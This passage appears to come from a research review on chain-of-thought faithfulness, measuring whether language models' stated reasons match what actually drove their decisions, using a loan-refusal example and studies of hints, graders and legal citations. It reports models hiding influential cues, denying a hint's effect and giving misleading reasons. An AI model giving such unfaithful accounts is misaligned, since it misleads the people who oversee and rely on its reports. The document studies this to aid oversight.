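The swapped logs described other mazes, so they could not have taught the models to search. Training on them must have helped in some other way, perhaps by giving the models more tokens over which to compute. In the lookup questions, by contrast, the model needed the name from one step to complete the next. The maze result also comes from small, specially trained models that wrote search logs instead of ordinary sentences. Still, it is a reason to think that writing before answering may improve a model's answer even if what it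 writes does not describe how it reached that answer.

### Measuring a run that has already finished

After the loan model has refused an application, a researcher can run the network over the saved text and record attention weights, gradients or log probabilities. This cannot change the original decision. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane confirmed that their procedure worked as intended by copying in internal states after the model had answered. The answer changed in 0% of cases at every layer.

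The researcher can also repeat a model's run exactly. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane fixed the random seeds and always took the model's most probable next token, so any change in the answer had to come from what they altered. Russo and colleagues could not do this with their students, who would have remembered each problem, so they had to compare different people doing the same task. This is one reason their estimates were uncertain.

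Most ways of estimating influence require making a copy of the run and changing it. This doesn't affect the original decision, but the result describes what happened in the copy.

| Procedure | Effect on the original verdict | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Record internal states or gradients for the saved text | None | The text as the model wrote it |
| Delete the note and keep the reasoning | None | The old reasoning attached to a file that did not produce it |
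| Edit one step and let the model continue | None | A run that contains a step the model did not write |
| Delete the note and let the model reason afresh | None | New decisions about a different file |
| Ask for an explanation after the verdict | None | A new piece of text about the verdict |
| Tell the model in advance that it must explain | Possible | A decision made under that instruction |

Mouselab changes the decision that researchers want to study. The first four procedures do not; deleting the note, for example, changes only a copy. But a copy can be unrepresentative, as in the *Thought Branches* runs where models ignored or soon corrected the sentences that researchers had inserted.

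### Requests for explanations

If a researcher asks for an explanation only after the verdict, the model could not have prepared for the question, unlike the students who knew they would have to report their thoughts. If the instruction to explain is in the prompt from the start, the model reads it before deciding, and the verdict may change. Researchers can test for this by running the same applications with and without the instruction and comparing the refusals. Russo and colleagues recommended the same kind of comparison for people.

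An explanation can also affect later decisions. Suppose the loan model handles several applications in one conversation, and someone asks why it refused the first. The model writes that two missed repayments are always disqualifying, and that sentence becomes part of the input for the second application. The model may then apply the rule even if the rule had nothing to do with the first refusal, much as Wilson and Schooler's students may have come to rely on the criteria they had just thought of. Starting a new conversation for each application would prevent this.

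Other findings from research on people need more care when applied to language models. Speaking can interfere with mental addition because people can hold few partial results in mind, but writing gives a language model more steps in which to compute and a record of its partial results. That finding is therefore no reason to expect written reasoning to make a model worse at arithmetic. Embarrassment in front of an experimenter is also a poor explanation for a model's behavior. However, a prompt that mentions an audit changes the input, and the effect of that change can be tested like any other.

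People combined cues differently when the cues were hidden and they had to search for them, and AI agents might too. If so, making an agent open documents one at a time to record its search may change its decisions. Researchers could test this by also giving it the same documents all at once and comparing its decisions.

### Training on reports or scores

Training, unlike measuring, changes the model itself. Valmeekam and colleagues further trained their maze models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to correct solutions. The models found more correct paths, but their logs did not become more valid, and in some cases became less valid. Rewarding correct answers therefore does not reliably produce accurate reasoning.

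A developer might instead reward the loan model whenever the evidence it names matches the evidence with high importance scores. The model could earn this reward by describing its decisions more accurately. It could also start basing its decisions on evidence that is easy to name. Its reports would then become accurate because its decisions had changed, which is reactivity again, though the change might be welcome if the model stopped relying on the reviewer's note. Or the model could learn to write in a way that gives the named evidence high scores, and the scores would no longer measure what they measured before training. To tell which of these had happened, the developer would need a test that was not used in training, such as deleting the note from new applications and counting how many verdicts change.

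## How stated reasons are scored against an importance trajectory

Before comparing a chain of thought with the numbers in an importance trajectory, a researcher has to decide which sentences make a claim about what the decision depended on, and what each one claims.

### Turning the text into claims

A model can do several things with a piece of evidence in its reasoning. The sentences in this table are invented.

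| What the text does | Example | What the trace should show if the text is right |
|---|---|---|
| Names a fact | "The applicant earns $31,000 a year." | Nothing in particular |
| Weighs it | "An income at this level counts slightly against approval." | A small effect towards refusal |
| Rejects it | "I am giving the reviewer's recommendation no weight." | No effect |
| Rests the conclusion on it | "I am declining because of the missed repayments." | A large effect towards refusal |

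A low importance score for income would not contradict a sentence that mentions the applicant's earnings without claiming that they affected the decision. Coders who treat every mention as a reason will therefore find too many false attributions, while those who accept only sentences containing "because" will miss evidence that the model clearly used.

A coding scheme is a set of written rules for these decisions. In the loan case, a coder might give each of E1 to E4 one of four labels: presented as a reason, denied as a reason, mentioned without a claim, or absent. "The overall profile raises concerns" names no evidence, so the coder should set it aside. The coder should still report how many such sentences there were, because a model could otherwise avoid false attributions by being vague.

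Two people should code some of the texts independently to check that the rules are clear. Cohen's kappa corrects their rate of agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each ignored the text but used each label as often as they usually do.

The choice of scoring rules can greatly change the result. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examined 10,276 responses in which one of 12 open models had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint. Three classifiers checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A list of 38 search patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the responses. When a panel of three language models also checked the responses that the patterns had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked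 to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found an acknowledgement in 69.7%.

The gap was widest for hints in which someone such as a professor suggested an answer. The patterns and panel together found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of these cases, and Sonnet found one in 53.9%. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of cases, but about 53.7% agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.06. The two methods also ranked the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 under the patterns and panel but seventh under Sonnet.

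In a typical disputed passage, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, then says that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. The patterns classify this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet does not. Young considers both readings defensible, and both fit the text. However, the model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. A yes-or-no code cannot record both that the model mentioned the hint and that it denied the hint's influence.

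### Silence and denial

A researcher should therefore score denial separately from silence. If the loan model's explanation omits the reviewer's note, a careful reader may still wonder whether the note mattered, but a false statement that the note had no weight gives the reader a reason to stop wondering. Silence is also harder to interpret, because any short explanation leaves things out. Duncker's warning that a protocol is reliable mainly for what it does contain applies here too.

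Some answer formats remove the distinction between omitting an influence and denying it. Zhou and colleagues told models to end each answer with a line beginning "RELIED ON", followed by the information the answer depended on or the word "none". When the prompt contained only one piece of information, a model that wrote "none" was denying that the information had influenced its answer. The researchers also examined 50 omissions by a model they had trained to fill in this line accurately. In 32 of them, the model presented the influenced answer as its own knowledge.

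Language models now do much of the coding of stated reasons. For the "RELIED ON" line, the judge model agreed closely with two human annotators (kappa 0.89 to 0.95). Ordinary reasoning is harder to code than a line with a fixed format, and Young had no human labels to check the classifiers against. The fixed line also left some room for interpretation. In one comparison, Zhou and colleagues found that counting a copied metadata tag as an attribution halved the improvement from training.

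The score can also depend on which text the researcher codes. In the same study, the trained model often drafted a "RELIED ON" line in its reasoning, and in 26% of those responses the final line contradicted the draft, which a single score covering both would hide.

### Which part of the trajectory to use

Suppose the loan model writes, "There were missed repayments in March and April." Deleting the repayment history makes this sentence much less probable, since the model can no longer copy the months from the file. So the history gets a high importance score for any sentence that restates it, whether or not it affected the verdict. If the researcher compared each claim with the scores for the sentence that makes it, almost every explicit claim would look accurate.

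The researcher should compare the model's claims about the refusal with the importance scores for the verdict. These scores can include credit passed back through the reasoning, though some of that credit may also reflect copying.

### Omission, false attribution and balanced accuracy

The simplest comparison asks only whether each piece of evidence was used and whether the text presents it as a reason. Let $U = 1$ if the decision used a piece of evidence and $R = 1$ if the text presents it as a reason. Then:

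$$\text{omission rate} = P(R = 0 \mid U = 1)$$

$$\text{false-attribution rate} = P(R = 1 \mid U = 0)$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{omission rate} + \text{false-attribution rate}\right)$$

Zhou and colleagues use these definitions and pool the results over many questions. A model that names all of the evidence, none of it or a random selection has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, regardless of how much of the evidence was influential.

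In the loan case, suppose that the paragraph gives the income (E1) and the repayment history (E2) as reasons, and that a piece counts as used if it has at least 15% of the importance. With credit passed back through the reasoning, the history has 18% and the reviewer's note (E4) has 69%, so these two count as used. The model omitted the note and wrongly gave the income as a reason. It made one error on the two used pieces and one on the two unused pieces, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50.

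If the researcher counts only direct importance, the history's share falls to 11% and the note is the only piece that counts as used. Citing the history becomes a second false attribution, and balanced accuracy falls to 0.17, even though the model, its decision and its paragraph have not changed.

The threshold matters as well:

| Threshold | Used, with credit passed back | Balanced accuracy | Used, direct importance only | Balanced accuracy |
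|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | E1, E2, E4 | 0.83 | E2, E4 | 0.50 |
| 10% | E2, E4 | 0.50 | E2, E4 | 0.50 |
| 15% | E2, E4 | 0.50 | E4 | 0.17 |
| 20% | E4 | 0.17 | E4 | 0.17 |

The note counts as omitted in every row and under both measures. The verdicts on the income and the history depend on choices that the data can't settle, so a researcher should report those verdicts as unsettled.

Coding makes a difference too. If the paragraph only states the income, without calling it a reason, the false attribution disappears and the first score at the 15% threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.75. (One application gives only four data points, so a real study would pool hundreds.)

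### Why omissions alone are not enough

Some tests count only omissions. In one by Atanasova and colleagues, researchers insert a word into a question and call the model's explanation unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the word. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation, which would include every influential word without showing which words were influential.

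They propose measuring whether explanations mention influential words more often than other words. For each inserted word, they calculate how far the model's probabilities moved:

$$I = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left| P_{\text{after}}(y) - P_{\text{before}}(y) \right|$$

The score is the correlation between a word's influence, $I$, and whether the explanation mentions that word. If mentions are unrelated to influence, the expected correlation is zero.

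*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, a later paper by Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), gives two examples. In the first, a model had to say how the sentence "A teacher is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip" related to a description of a teacher warning students in a museum. It answered "neutral". When the researchers inserted "exultantly" before "enjoy", the model gave "contradiction" a probability of 97%, so $I$ was 0.97, and its explanation mentioned the inserted word. In the second, adding "greyish" to the description of a building moved the probabilities almost as far, but the explanation did not mention it.

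The correlation can reveal problems that a count of omissions misses. In the 2024 experiments, Llama 2 70B left out influential words in 24% of cases on a set of common-sense questions and 29% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But its correlation was much lower on the common-sense questions, at 0.08 compared with 0.41 on the other test. Its explanations of the common-sense answers repeated much of the question, so they mentioned influential and uninfluential words at similar rates.

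These tests check whether an explanation contains the word or its stem, so they would count an explanation that used a synonym as an omission and one that mentioned the word in a nonsensical argument as a success.

Correlation also depends on how common influential words are, a weakness Siegel and colleagues identified in the later paper. Suppose an explanation mentions 80% of influential words and 20% of the others. If half of the words are influential, the correlation between mention and influence is 0.60. If there is only one influential word for every hundred others, the correlation falls to 0.15, even though the explanations are just as good. In one of their datasets, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of a large Qwen model. When influential words are this rare, mentioning too much lowers the correlation more than mentioning too little, so short explanations look more faithful.

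One solution is to ask each model for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plot the share of influential words they mention against the share of uninfluential words they mention. The area under the resulting curve runs from 0.5 to 1 and doesn't depend on how rare influential words are. The method needs only the model's text, so it also works with closed models.

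Among the 75 models tested, larger models were generally more faithful than smaller ones in the same family, and faithfulness rose with accuracy on the task. Siegel and colleagues caution that these were ordinary tasks, which gave an accurate model little incentive to hide how it decided. The trend may not hold for evidence that a model would be criticised for using, such as an applicant's postcode.

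### Comparing whole concepts

The loan file contains facts rather than random adjectives. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a method for concepts of this kind. An assistant model lists the concepts in a question, suggests other values for each, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The causal effect of a concept $C$ is the average change in the model's distribution of answers:

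$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{KL}\left( P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\Vert\, P(Y \mid x) \right)$$

Here $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with the value changed from $c$ to $c'$, and $D_{KL}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The implied effect of a concept is how often the explanations present it as influential, averaged over the original and changed questions. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects across the concepts in a question.

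In one example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job and chose the woman 74% of the time. After the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. The effect of gender is about 0.42 by the formula above. The explanations imply an effect of zero, because none of them mentioned gender. Most cited the candidates' traits and skills.

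Matton and colleagues also found that models' explanations left out the influence of safety measures on answers to questions about social bias, and misstated which evidence had influenced answers to medical questions. A single score would not have revealed either pattern. For a bank, a list showing both effects for each concept is more useful than the correlation, because the list shows that the note is missing.

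This method measures total effects, so its results can differ from those of a trajectory that keeps the original reasoning. It also assumes that researchers can change one concept without changing the others, which is doubtful for an applicant's income and postcode.

The correlation needs no threshold, but it reflects only the pattern of mentions. If the explanations mentioned every concept half as often, the score would stay the same. In the loan case, the correlation between importance and being named is −0.47 with credit passed back and −0.55 with direct importance only, so the choice that cut balanced accuracy from 0.50 to 0.17 makes little difference here.

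### Comparing what drives the answer with what drives the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, avoid coding the text altogether. Their measure, CC-SHAP, asks whether the same parts of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation. They estimate the Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ of each input token $j$ for each output token $t$, divide by the total size of the contributions, and average over the $T$ tokens of the output:

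$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}$$

This gives one list of contributions for the answer and another for the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites.

CC-SHAP can give a high score to an explanation that omits an important input, as the loan case shows. Deletion scores can stand in for Shapley values, and the last sentence of the reasoning can serve as the explanation. The two sets of scores in the earlier loan table have a cosine similarity of 0.89, although the model never mentions the note. The similarity is high because the note strongly influenced both the verdict and the sentence. CC-SHAP would give the same result if the model had denied in that sentence that the note had any influence, provided that the contributions were the same.

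A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. The refusal may depend only on whether there were missed repayments, but the model has to use their dates and amounts to describe them. Its explanation could be accurate even though it drew on different parts of the file than the refusal did.

Parcalabescu and Frank themselves say that CC-SHAP and earlier tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. In their view, a test that compares outputs can show that a model's answers and explanations are consistent, but the model might produce them by separate internal processes. They regard consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. When they ran the existing tests on the same 11 models, the results differed widely. On one task, the share of responses from Llama 2 7B that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test.

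The criticism is strongest against explanations presented as descriptions of how the model reasoned. "I refused because of the missed repayments" is only a claim that the refusal depended on the repayments. A researcher can test that claim by changing the repayments and checking whether the verdict changes, without knowing whether the network produced the verdict and the explanation in the same way.

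### Dependence that the reasoning does not account for

Reasoning also has a structure. The loan model might infer from the missed repayments that the applicant is a poor risk, then base the refusal on that inference. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, test whether a model's dependence on its earlier steps matches the structure of its written reasoning.

A separate language model reads the response and identifies, for each step, a minimal set of earlier steps from which it follows, given the problem. This set is the step's support. The researchers then compute the probabilities of each token in the step under three conditions: with all the earlier steps in view, with only the support, and with no earlier steps. They define two quantities for step $i$:

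$$D_{1,i} = \sum_t D_{KL}\left( p_t^{\text{all}} \,\Vert\, p_t^{\text{support}} \right), \qquad D_{2,i} = \sum_t D_{KL}\left( p_t^{\text{support}} \,\Vert\, p_t^{\text{none}} \right)$$

$D_2$ is the dependence that the expressed support explains, and $D_1$ is the dependence on everything else the model wrote earlier. The unfaithfulness of the step is $D_1/(D_1 + D_2)$. Suppose a step is one token, either "decline" or "approve", and the probability of "decline" is 0.9 with all the earlier steps, 0.8 with only the support and 0.5 with neither. Then $D_1$ is 0.04, $D_2$ is 0.19 and the step is 16% unfaithful. Summing $D_1$ and $D_2$ over all the steps and the answer gives a score for the whole response.

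To check that the measure responds to hidden influences, Liu and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model extra information and told it not to acknowledge receiving it. When they told the model that an expert endorsed its original answer, the unfaithfulness score for the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one mathematics dataset, from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder one, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that required several facts. The unfaithfulness score for the whole response did not rise. When they instead gave the model an outline of the reasoning, the score for the whole response rose from 26.0% to 32.8% on the questions that required several facts, but by only about one percentage point on mathematics.

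The measure can help to locate a hidden influence, but the effects are mostly small. Each score is a share, so it could also rise because the answer depended less on its support rather than more on other steps. Models were generally less certain of answers that scored as more unfaithful, but unfaithfulness was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct.

The results depend on the model used to identify which steps support which. Three such models gave largely the same answers, with an overlap of 0.92 to 0.95 (1 is perfect), but they could still share the same mistakes.

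A larger limitation for the loan case is that the prompt stays in view under all three conditions, so $D_1$ would not include any direct effect of the note on the verdict. To include it, a researcher could treat the pieces of evidence as steps. The support would be the evidence that the reasoning cites (the income and repayment history), and $D_1$ would measure how much adding the rest of the file changes the verdict's probability.

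### When either reason would have been enough

All of these scores work poorly for the second loan applicant, whose repayment history and reviewer's note would each have led to refusal on its own. Deleting only one of them doesn't change the refusal, so both look unused, and any stated reason would count as a false attribution.

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) use a rule for two inputs in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*. They record the model's answer with both inputs and with each one alone, then note which inputs alone produce the same answer as both together.

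| Which input alone reproduces the joint answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Only A | A was decisive |
| Only B | B was decisive |
| Each of them | Either sufficed |
| Neither of them | Both were needed |

They apply the rule to the model's behavior and to its predictions of that behavior. To get the predictions, they give the model both inputs and have it state the answer it would have given with each one alone.

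The test covered ten models that handle both text and images. When the models assigned genres to films from a plot summary and a poster, both inputs were needed in 38% of cases, but the models' statements implied this in only 14%. In 49% of cases the statements implied that the text alone was decisive, but it was in only 26%. On a problem about flow through a network, presented as both text and a picture, the statements implied in 88% of cases that either version would suffice, but this was true in 55%.

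The stated and actual answers came from different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. The film results also depend on the strict requirement that genres match exactly. If the plot summary alone produced three of a film's four genres and the poster produced the fourth, this rule would count both as needed, even though the summary supplied most of the answer.

The rule also needs a run with neither input. Without one, it would count the history and the note as each sufficient even for a model that refused every loan, because that model would refuse with either input alone. For the second applicant, the probability of refusal is 0.20 with neither input and 0.95 with either one alone, so each was sufficient on its own.

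Researchers can score stated reasons more precisely if they distinguish whether a factor was sufficient for a decision from whether it was necessary. Suppose an applicant's repayment history was enough for the model to refuse a loan, but the model would have refused without it too. "The repayment history was enough to justify refusal" would then be accurate, and "I would have approved the loan if not for the repayment history" would be false. "I refused because of the repayment history" could mean either, and a coder should not have to guess which.

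### Baselines that a score has to beat

A much simpler method might also reach a balanced accuracy of 0.8. One way to check is to show an outside reader, either a person or another model, the file and the verdict but not the reasoning, and have them guess which evidence mattered. Nisbett and Wilson made a comparison like this with observers. An outsider who knew that the bank had refused the loan would probably name the missed repayments too. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point when they say that introspection would require a model to report dependence that nobody could predict from the information the model received.

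A still simpler baseline is to name whatever information agrees with the answer. In the same study, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89 on users' suggestions. It did well because models rarely give a particular wrong answer unless someone suggests it, so when an answer agrees with a wrong suggestion, the suggestion usually influenced it. On only the answers that agreed with the suggestion, the rule named the suggestion every time, so it necessarily scored 0.5. Models the researchers had trained to report influence scored between 0.69 and 0.82 on those answers, which is better evidence that the reports contain information about influence.

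In the loan case, the rule would list the missed repayments and the note, since both support refusal. With credit passed back and a 15% threshold, it would classify all four pieces of evidence correctly, while the model's own paragraph scores 0.50.

Shuffling tests whether the reasons fit the particular case. The researcher pairs the paragraph about one applicant with the trajectory for another, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. If the loan model always cites the repayment history, and the history usually matters, its reasons will score well even when paired with another applicant's trajectory. Only the margin by which true pairings outscore shuffled ones is evidence that the model's reasons track individual decisions. The researcher should shuffle refusals only with other refusals, since reasons for refusing one applicant would fit another applicant's approval badly.

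## What comparisons of stated and measured evidence have found

Most studies of this question plant a cue in a prompt, select the cases in which the cue changes the model's answer, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 and showed that cues such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers could influence models without appearing in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases in which it had influenced the model, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

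### Cues that models leave out

Young ran the same test on 12 open-weight models, using six kinds of hint in 498 multiple-choice questions. The models acknowledged influential hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, although the classifier comparison described earlier, which used the same responses, showed that the models' ranking depends on how researchers code the text. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hints' influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that answers mention less because they are shorter.

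Explanations written after a verdict can be worse. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) studied language models as graders of other texts, which is a common use. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose the better of two answers or two stories and gave a brief reason. The researchers labelled one text as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o picked the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when it had the 2025 label and in 42 when it had the 1950 label, so the swap must have changed at least 30 verdicts. Calling the author an expert instead of an unknown source made a difference of 18 points.

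Neither model mentioned a label in its reasons in any condition. Both cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead. Omitting the labels may have been correct in many cases, because a verdict that stays the same after the swap did not depend on them. But for the 30 or more pairs where GPT-4o's verdict changed, the labels had decided the outcome and the reasons left them out.

An AI agent may also find a cue while using a tool, as the loan model would if it had to look up the reviewer's note in the bank's records. Gema, Rajani and Saxena (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, built FACE-Eval, a set of 5,100 test cases, to study this. Each cue indicates which answer the user would prefer. It appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and either as a plain summary or as raw material from which the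 model has to infer the preference. Every model was more likely to adopt a cue without acknowledging it when the cue came from a tool. In 28 of 30 comparisons, models were also more likely to do this when they had to infer the preference.

Scoring rules also affect these rates. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which also uses FACE-Eval, counts a cue as acknowledged only if the reasoning names it and treats it as shaping the answer, and counts doubtful cases as unacknowledged. This strict rule raises the number of omissions counted for every kind of cue, so the difference between tool outputs and user messages is more informative than either rate alone.

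### Naming a suggestion only when it mattered

These tests measure only omissions, but Zhou and colleagues also counted false attributions. They asked eleven frontier models 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, adding a user's tentative suggestion of a right or wrong answer. They then checked each model's final "RELIED ON" line with the removal test described earlier.

Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.66. The table shows some of the frontier models, along with a small open model before and after the training described below.

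| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named the suggestion when it was not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

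Nine of the eleven frontier models named influential suggestions in at most 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini named them more often, but also credited many suggestions that made no difference. GPT-5 mini's attributions were almost useless, because it named suggestions nearly as often when they did not matter as when they did.

Even a low rate of false attribution can mislead a reader when real influence is rare. Suggestions influenced Claude Opus 5.5 in only 126 of roughly 3,400 cases. It credited the suggestion in 10% of those cases, or about 13, and in 2% of the rest, or around 60. So on these questions, most of the suggestions it credited had not changed its answer.

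The same model can also report one kind of cue well and another badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated reasoning cited user suggestions in 8% of the cases where they influenced its answer. It cited an answer key in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, in 92% of the cases where the key influenced the answer, and never cited the key as an influence when it wasn't one. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini never cited the answer key when it influenced their answers, but there were only 8 such cases for GPT-5 and 14 for GPT-5 mini. A bank could not assume that a model that reports a customer's suggestion would also report a reviewer's note.

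### Training models to report influence

Zhou and colleagues then tried to train four open models to attribute their answers accurately. For each training question, they measured whether the supplied information had influenced the answer and rewrote the final line to match, leaving the model's reasoning and answer unchanged. On the main test set, training raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.86, with 14% omissions and 14% false attributions. The other three models reached 0.85 to 0.90.

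Several comparisons suggest that the models learned more than a format. Qwen3-8B scored 0.50 after training on the same final lines shuffled between questions. The untrained model scored 0.51 when told to name only information that had changed its answer. The trained model could have relied on a simpler signal, such as whether it already knew the answer, but it did better than the researchers did by asking the untrained model whether it knew.

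In another version, the researchers trained the model on reasoning with an added sentence that acknowledged the suggestion whenever it had been influential. The reasoning then had a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the final line remained at 0.50 and left out every influential suggestion. Together with Young's keyword counts, this is strong evidence that researchers have to score the reasoning and the answer separately.

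The skill also transferred unevenly. Training a model only on user suggestions lowered its balanced accuracy at reporting the influence of tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53. In validation tests, the model wrote "none" in 63 of 75 cases where a tool's output had determined its answer. Training on four kinds of information improved reports about some untrained kinds more than others, by 0.11 for a user's claimed expertise but only 0.01 for notes in the system prompt. When two pieces of information supported different answers, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.64 to 0.75. But when the influential piece was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models named it only 8% to 9% of the time.

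### Whether answers depend on the evidence they name

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether models' verdicts depend on the legal authority they cite as a reason. They instructed seven open models to name the authority for each verdict, then changed the authority while keeping the facts the same. For example, they asked whether a set of facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture.

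The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of responses. Changing that authority altered 30.0% to 76.7% of verdicts in human-rights and US Supreme Court cases, and 43.3% to 50.0% of verdicts about contract clauses. Rewording the human-rights question without changing its meaning altered 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, so instability alone does not explain the larger effect of changing the article.

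A model that used the authority can still give the same verdict, for example when the facts violate neither article and "no violation" is correct both times. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the two correct verdicts differ. For contracts, this left 12 of the 30 cases per model, and the models changed their verdicts in 50.0% to 66.7% of them. A model that always applied the clause correctly would have changed its verdict in all 12. But some of the shortfall may be ordinary legal error, in which a model relies on the clause but misunderstands it. The models answered only 57.7% to 76.7% of the contract questions correctly.

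In another test, the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and at most 21.7% of answers changed. The surrounding text still described the law, so the name may have been redundant, just as either reason for refusing the second loan applicant was enough without the other. The audit is convincing evidence that naming an authority is a poor sign that an answer depends on it, particularly since the prompt required models to name one. But it only roughly measures how often answers don't depend on the authority they name, because many of the confidence intervals span 20 points or more.

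The gap that Zhang and colleagues found between recognising the more reliable source and responding to it also varies among leading models. Swapping the sources' track records completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices, but changed those of Kimi-K2.6 by 88.3 percentage points, Grok 4.3 by 73.0, Claude Opus 4.7 by 33.0 and GPT-5.4 by 6.3, although all of them recognised the better record at least 98.8% of the time. Whether the reports came from independent observations shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points but had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol's. A statement that the model had relied on the sources' track records would therefore be much more accurate from GPT-6 Sol than from GPT-5.4.

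These patterns can change with the prompt. Zhang and colleagues gave two Qwen models a structured record of the evidence, then added an explicit principle for weighing that evidence. The principle increased the effect of track records by 39.2 points in one model and 47.2 in the other. Measurements of which evidence a model uses under one set of instructions may therefore not apply under another.

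### Models that hold known weights

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to research on human self-insight. The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with randomly chosen weights for five attributes, and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each one. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos and might strongly dislike high ceilings. The models never saw the weights. The researchers then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, as in policy capturing, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

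The stated and recovered weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the weights were random, nobody could infer from general knowledge how Macbeth, for example, weighs ceilings. This makes Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders easy. The original models, without the training, served as outsiders, and their reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the trained models had learned.

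The researchers then trained the models to state the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose further, to 0.74 and 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues compare these figures with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people. However, the human figure is an average of separate correlations for each person, whereas the model figures pool attributes from many kinds of decision, so they measure different things.

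The practice also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model could use common sense about what people value in a product to help guess these preferences.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. A model that learns to choose as Macbeth does might also learn to describe Macbeth's tastes, without examining how it makes a particular choice. The models also reported their attribute weights only when asked, so they might still leave the most important attribute out of an ordinary chain of thought.

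### Comparisons with a step-by-step trace

These studies change the input, or train the model to have a known preference, and observe what it does. Far fewer studies compare stated reasons with a step-by-step trace. A handful come close, but no known study tracks how important each piece of evidence is throughout a chain of thought and scores the text's claims against the result. There may be others, since researchers use many different names for these measurements.

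CC-SHAP averages over the whole explanation and does not account for what the explanation claims. The measure by Liu, Zhang and Lei tracks how each step depends on earlier reasoning, but not how it depends on the prompt.

Sadhu and colleagues decoded the model's current verdict from its internal states at the end of each sentence. They treated the model as committed once this verdict stopped changing. In the main human-rights comparison, models named the relevant article again at or after that point in 20.0% to 70.0% of cases. This trace shows when the verdict formed, but not what influenced it. Whether a model repeats an article's name also doesn't establish whether it used the article.

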